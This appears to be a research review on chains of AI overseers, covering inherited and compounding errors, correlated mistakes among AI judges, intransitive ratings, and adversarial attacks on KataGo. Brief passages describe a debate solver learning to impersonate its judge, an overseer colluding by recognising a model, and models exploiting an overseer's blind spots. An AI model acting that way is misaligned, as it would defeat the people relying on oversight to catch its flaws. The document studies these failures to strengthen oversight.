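Whether a student model learns its teacher's errors depends partly on the training objective. Two common objectives compare the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to each piece of text. Forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, including mistakes. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing text that the teacher gives a low probability, so it does little to teach the student a mistake it never makes.

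*ErrOPD* (2026) reports tests in which researchers planted errors in teachers. Two teachers made one such error in 48% and 78% of their answers, but students trained with reverse KL made it in none of 800 samples per run. In another test, the teacher sometimes put a made-up ID at a certain place in a list. Students trained with forward KL didn't copy that ID, but in 12% of samples they put something other than a real ID there. The training lasted only 42 steps, so it's unclear whether longer training would pass on more errors.

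Errors can also grow. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a method related to iterated amplification. A fixed rule combines a model's answers to the parts of a harder problem, and the model then trains on the result. One task was to find a route through a row of connected rooms, which started with one room and grew by one in each of 12 rounds. The last column of this table shows the expected result if the starting model crossed each room separately, with independent mistakes and no repair.

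| Starting accuracy on one room | Average accuracy on 2 to 13 rooms at the end | Average from multiplying the starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 19.4% | 25% |
| 99.4% | 80.9% | 96% |

Both models ended up below the product, so there is no sign that later rounds corrected earlier errors. The comparison is rough, because the final model finds the whole route in one go and can make new kinds of mistakes. But the error rate rose from 0.6% at the start to 19%, which suggests that a very good first model is not enough.

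In a second task, correct partial sums could combine into a wrong answer. The rule was to split long numbers into blocks, add each pair of blocks and write the sums side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, where the block sums 33 and 77 give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 33 and 105, which give 33105 instead of 3405. Models trained on labels produced this way improved at first and then got worse. Filtering out sums with a carry between blocks solved the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they knew exactly when their rule would fail.

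The third task had a gap that filtering couldn't close. The model had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. To label longer strings, the rule joined two strings and took the longer of their two runs. If the longest run crossed the join, the label was too short, and a filter could remove that label but couldn't supply the right one. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the true run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part, but the model's overall accuracy was high, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the failure.

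Shin and colleagues also prove that the error rate of the joined labels is at most the chance that at least one part is wrong plus the chance that the rule fails when every part is right. If the rule never fails when every part is right, and one wrong part always makes the joined label wrong, the error rate lies between the worst part's error rate and the sum of all the parts' error rates. For 13 parts that are each wrong 1% of the time, the joined label is wrong between 1% and 13% of the time, depending on how much the errors overlap.

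### How overlap changes the odds

The same is true of overseers. As in the eleven-step chain, a plain chain, where every step must succeed, succeeds more often when its steps fail on the same cases. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 90% of cases when they fail on the same ones, 81% when their failures are independent, and 80% when they never fail together.

By contrast, extra checkers at a single step help more when their errors are independent. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of flaws, and one alarm is enough to stop a bad model. Together they miss only 0.1% of flaws if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same flaws, in which case the second and third checkers add nothing.

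Real models fall somewhere in between. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. When both have an error rate *p* and the correlation is *φ*, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + *φ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. The middle column below uses that figure for overseers that each fail 10% of the time. With more than two overseers, the correlation alone doesn't determine the result, so the column also relies on the assumptions that case difficulty follows a beta distribution and that overseers fail independently on equally hard cases.

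| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps both succeed | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Ten steps all succeed | 35% | 69% | 90% |
| Two checkers both miss | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Three checkers all miss | 0.1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Ten checkers all miss | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6% | 10% |

A moderate correlation doubles the ten-step chain's chance of success, but it also makes three checkers 27 times as likely to miss a flaw. Overseers that fail 10% of the time aren't good enough for a chain either way, so most designs would need the extra checkers, and the correlation makes those designs less reliable.

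Shared errors also make repair harder. If overseers share every mistake, the chain with a 90% success rate fails at every step in the other 10% of cases, and no later overseer notices what an earlier one missed. Clymer hopes that agents will find and fix one another's faults, but this requires them to have different faults. A developer can't count both on overlapping errors to keep the chain's overall success rate from falling with each added step and on varied errors to allow repairs.

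### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

To measure overlap, one has to allow for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

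similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would, by chance, both choose the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can reach 1. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it also reflects their confidence.

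Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Using a different type of architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

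If the trend continues, the overseers near the top of a chain will share the most mistakes. This would raise the chance that every step in the chain succeeds but make panels of overseers less reliable, and people are least able to step in near the top.

Similarity also affects what a student can learn. Goel and colleagues trained strong student models on labels from weaker supervisors, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The supervisors had already been trained on the tasks, so they started ahead of their students.

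| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct answers | 86.3% |

Student models gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

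Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. So when a student was capable of avoiding the supervisor's error, the error survived about 28% of the time. In the arithmetic of inherited errors, a survival rate that low would stop errors from building up. But the figure leaves out errors that the student would have made anyway, and those should become more common as models grow more alike.

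An overseer can also be biased toward models similar to itself. When nine models judged answers without seeing the solutions, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. In a chain built from successive versions of one model, every overseer would be judging a close relative.

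Goel and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results are correlational. To prove that similarity causes the effects, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows a good way to do that. Goel and colleagues also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the open-ended work that a real overseer would check.

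### Nine judges with two votes

Kohli measured what overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already given their opinion, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation *φ* among *k* judges into a number of independent votes:

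effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Nine judges with an average correlation *φ* of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and five are equivalent to 1.96. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, identifying the best judge requires correct answers.

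Unanimous verdicts matter most for a chain, because a cautious developer might approve a model only if every judge agreed. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. An error rate of 9.1% corresponds to a lead of 400 rating points, and each step of a ten-step chain needs three times that lead for the chain to succeed 99% of the time.

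Using judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

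Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable answers, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and the nine models all count as wrong if they agree on a reasonable minority reading. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. By the same formula, panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets. Christiano's voting scheme assumed copies that fail on different inputs, but these models often fail on the same ones, even though different companies built most of them.

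### Choosing a supervisor without knowing the answers

Accuracy is a poor guide for developers who want to manage the overlap by choosing their weak supervisors, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. A student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, much as a straight line fitted to wobbly data follows the slope and ignores the wobble. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because in the second it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error.

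A very inaccurate supervisor can be a good teacher if its errors are of a kind the student won't pick up. Weighting supervisors by their own errors can leave the student far from the best available result.

Comparing the supervisors with one another doesn't solve this. Suppose three supervisors estimate the same quantity and all are 3 too high. Their answers differ by the same amounts as they would without the bias, so no amount of unlabelled data will reveal it. Li and Cai construct two situations in which everything a developer can observe without correct answers is identical, but the best mixture of two supervisors is 5 to 3 in one and 3 to 5 in the other. Any method that relies only on those observations must do badly in at least one of the two situations. This result formalises the worry that a chain of overseers can't detect a mistake they all share.

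A limited number of correct answers can be enough to choose among supervisors. In this model, the expected loss from choosing badly is proportional to the number of open questions about the supervisors divided by the number of correct answers, so doubling the answers halves the loss. The number of open questions is always smaller than the number of supervisors, however complex the student is. Choosing among five supervisors takes far fewer correct answers than training a student from scratch.

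The proofs cover only linear students and squared error, and all the experiments used synthetic data, so the exact rates may not carry over to large language models. But the bias that every supervisor shares doesn't depend on those assumptions. Developers need some answers from outside the group of supervisors to find it, and those become harder to get with every step up the chain.

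## How common are intransitive results in chess, Go, sport and language models?

A developer can use an imperfect rating scale if its errors are small or rare. If a coin toss settled every match between three players, the results would form a cycle, with each player beating one of the others, a quarter of the time. Ordinary contests mostly seem to produce fewer cycles than this chance rate, but a player that trains to beat one particular opponent can create a very strong cycle.

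### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like an upright spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level. There are few cycles at the lowest and highest skill levels and many in the middle.

Mid-level players have many different styles, and each style beats some of the others and loses to the rest. As players improve, they learn to handle every style, so results depend more on skill. At the lowest level, there are few ways to play badly enough to lose to everyone else.

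To test this on nine games, the researchers needed players at every level, so they ran two standard search programs at different settings. One looked between zero and nine moves ahead, and the other ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. They made 50 versions of each setting with different random seeds and added programs designed to lose, which gave about 1,000 players per game. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

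They then looked for the best mixture of players, meaning one that no single player could beat on average. The players in that mixture formed the first group. The researchers removed them, found the best mixture of the remaining players, and repeated this until no players were left. A large group means that many players counter one another. In all nine games, the groups were largest at middling skill and smaller among the weakest and strongest players.

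This is weaker evidence about the top of a chain than it seems. The Go boards were 3×3 and 4×4, while the usual board is 19×19. In noughts and crosses, nine moves fill the board, so a program that looks nine moves ahead plays perfectly and has no weakness to exploit, whereas nobody plays full-size Go perfectly. At middling skill levels, many players were versions of one program that differed only in their random seeds, so which of them beat which was probably close to arbitrary, and arbitrary results produce many cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling doesn't guarantee even coverage, and that the AlphaStar results reflect how DeepMind trained those agents.

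For full-size Go they offer a proof that the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each of these strategies uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is, reads its opponent's signal, and then plays to win or to lose accordingly. People don't play Go like this, and the proof doesn't show that cycles become rare among strong players. (A colluding overseer would do something similar, though, if it recognised a particular model and let it through.)

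In some games, the groups keep growing as players get stronger. One example is Blotto, in which each player divides a fixed number of units among several fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on as many fields as possible. The groups grow because a strong player has to be unpredictable. A very small version of poker seems to behave the same way. Oversight may have more in common with Blotto than with Go, since an overseer divides limited time among the parts of a piece of work, and a model with something to hide chooses where to hide it. If so, there is little reason to expect cycles to fade towards the top of a chain.

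### Human chess

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the spinning-top pattern in games between people. They collected over a billion records from two online chess sites, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. Cycles were most frequent at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700 in every year they examined. They suggest that many players may get stuck at those ratings partly because they have to learn to beat many different styles.

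The "players" in this analysis, however, were rating bands. The researchers averaged the results of everyone in one band against everyone in another, and counted a band as the winner if it scored even slightly more than half. A cycle among bands doesn't show that any three individual players form a cycle. Luck can also reverse a small difference. Elo predicts a score of 51.4% for a player rated ten points higher, but the weaker player would still come out ahead in nearly one in five sets of 1,000 games.

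The rarity of cycles at high and low ratings is even less certain. When the data had no games between two rating bands, the researchers used Elo's prediction instead, and Elo's predictions can't form a cycle. Such gaps are probably most common at the extremes, where there are fewest players. Cycles were most common at the ratings with the most players, so the method may have produced part of the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but it also groups human players into rating bands.

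### Tennis and StarCraft

Developers care more about how much cycles reduce the accuracy of predictions than about how many cycles there are. Lee and Chen (2025) measured this effect in two sports in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*. They fitted one model that gives each player a single rating, as Elo does, and a more flexible model that allows cycles. They limited the flexible model's complexity to keep it from fitting noise, then used both models to predict the 30% of matches they had set aside.

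| | Men's tennis, 2000–2018 | StarCraft II, 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 723 | 1,958 |
| Pairs of players who had met | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Correct predictions with one rating per player | 65.8% | 71.3% |
| Correct predictions with cycles allowed | 65.2% | 76.6% |

In tennis, allowing cycles made the predictions slightly worse. This doesn't rule out cycles, since a flexible model can lose accuracy when it has few matches per pair, but any cycles in tennis may have been too weak to improve the predictions.

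StarCraft predictions improved by 5.3 percentage points. In the fitted model, 70% of all triples of players included one who did at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker, though many of these triples may not be full cycles.

Lee and Chen suggest two reasons for the difference. StarCraft players choose among units that counter one another, while a tennis player can't change much by switching rackets. Professional tennis players also have to be well rounded, because opponents quickly find and exploit any weakness. Lee and Chen expect more cycles at lower levels, where a player might have a strong serve and a weak baseline game, but they haven't tested this.

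If the second reason is right, results among top tennis players are transitive partly because opponents keep attacking their weaknesses. An overseer that has mostly checked honest models hasn't faced that pressure to become well rounded.

### Language models as judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model judge's preferences form cycles. The judge compared three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time and in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) looked for cycles in judgments of long answers to questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses in a political science study.

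| Judge | Share of triples that broke transitivity |
|---|---|
| JEV | 0.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Coin tosses | 25% |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and newer models have since replaced the chatbots in the table. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts about twice as often when the three models being compared were close in ability as when they were far apart.

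More capable judges aren't always more consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) says earlier research showed that weaker judges produce more cycles, but *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a study in which consistency didn't improve steadily with capability. That study traced 85–90% of the inconsistencies to ties. For example, a judge might rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Something similar could happen in a chain of overseers, where each new model looks as safe as the one before but the last is clearly less safe than the first. Developers should therefore compare each model with much earlier ones as well as with its predecessor.

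Averaging removes most cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but small departures from additivity remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers were level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so Elo would predict the same win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo won 72%, a difference of 33 rating points. These departures changed the rankings. When the researchers ranked the models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn, only a fifth of the models kept the same place every time.

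People's votes show similar departures. In a selection of Chatbot Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model, but no single ordering fitted all the results. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 direct votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. These rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 rating points. A developer who used implied gaps to space a chain of such models would make this step over 40% larger than intended.

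So ratings show which side is stronger more reliably than they show by how much. When JEV preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C 98.4% of the time. Elo also implies that the preference for A over C should be at least as strong as either of the other two, and JEV followed this stricter rule only 80.2% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of the stricter rule in every model and dataset it tested, which neither random noise nor biases from the prompt explained.

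### A Go program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo is an open-source Go program far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a second program, solely to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position but couldn't look inside it. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

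The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats human professionals.

The adversary wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. An earlier adversary had instead tricked KataGo into passing too soon. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which learned the ring attack.

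People can use the ring attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are worth 850 points on the European scale.

Wang and colleagues point out that this cycle conflicts with the prediction that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The conflict is smaller if the prediction covers only strong players, because two of the players in the cycle are weak. But in the simplest version of the spinning top, every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, so KataGo, the adversary and an amateur would all have to belong to the same layer, even though KataGo is vastly better than the amateur. Czarnecki and colleagues had noticed a related danger, that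 a program trained to beat certain opponents may be very weak against everyone else.

### Why KataGo's rating gave no warning

A rating averages results over many opponents, so a flaw that seldom matters has almost no effect on it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the people who played it were mostly trying to make good moves, so dangerous rings presumably seldom arose. If a program that wins 99% of its games acquires a flaw that turns one win in 10,000 into a loss, its rating falls by less than two points, but an opponent that can exploit the flaw in every game will always win.

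The ratings that Engels and colleagues measured have the same limitation, because no Houdini had trained against a particular Guard. Suppose an overseer succeeds 99.9% of the time in games like these, a lead of 1,200 points. If a model then trained against that overseer and beat it as often as the adversary beats KataGo, the model would lead by over 600 points. The gap would shift by more than 1,800 points with no change in either side's general ability.

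This is an extreme example, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The adversary also needed many practice games against a fixed opponent. A model in everyday use might never get that many attempts, but a model being trained on an overseer's approval does. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, a solver trained only on a judge's approval learned to insert comments impersonating the judge.

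### Defences that held until the next attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the ring attack. First, they attacked a version of KataGo that its developer had already trained with a small share of games starting from ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability.

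| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Newly trained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The last column is for defended programs that examined 65,536 positions per move, so the new adversaries won even against extensive search. Most of the new attacks still used rings. People find these variations no harder to handle than the original attack, but the defended programs hadn't learned a general rule that covered them. One adversary used a completely different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

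The defences did make attacks take more computing power. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. The adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but 4% when the program examined 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But each defence prepared KataGo for the previous attack, so an attacker could still succeed by finding a new one.

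*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two kinds of network and reports that the ring attack, which had succeeded 70% of the time, then succeeded far less often. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against an attacker that also keeps learning became better at resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, including in tests they hadn't trained on.

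Training against many different opponents may help more than further rounds against one. In simplified training experiments, Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations of players cycled through strategies, while large enough populations almost always reached the strongest one. Using human chess data, Sanjaya and colleagues found that a population of 50 was enough. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo missed the ring attack because it had trained only against itself, and they recommend trying training with a population of strategies. *GPT-Red* found that attackers developed more varied attacks when they trained against several defenders.

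### Overseers of different kinds

Intransitivity can also work against an attacker. The adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without retraining. KataGo had beaten both programs, so they were weaker at ordinary Go. A second overseer can therefore help even if it is less capable than the first, provided it has different weaknesses.

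If either of two overseers can stop the work, an attack that fools one 97% of the time and the other 2.5% of the time gets past both at most 2.5% of the time. This protection is much weaker if the attacker can adapt, as the retrained adversary did against the transformer program. Experts have used the ring attack by hand against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other leading programs. The programs seem to share the weakness, and the attacker only has to adjust the details. Fooling two overseers at once would presumably be harder than fooling either alone, but a shared weakness makes it easier.

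All these programs trained by self-play. If Tseng and colleagues are right that this caused the weakness, a developer who wants varied overseers should vary their training methods as well as their network architectures.

Human overseers are very different from model overseers. Amateurs can defeat the adversary, although they would have no chance against KataGo. In a chain, people could keep checking some of the work at every step, even steps far above their own ability. They would miss most subtle flaws but might notice a crude trick that exploits a model overseer's blind spot.

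Developers could also keep one overseer out of training, so that no model could practise against it. They would probably have to keep records of successful attacks private too, because the researcher who beat KataGo by hand had learned how from the adversary's games.
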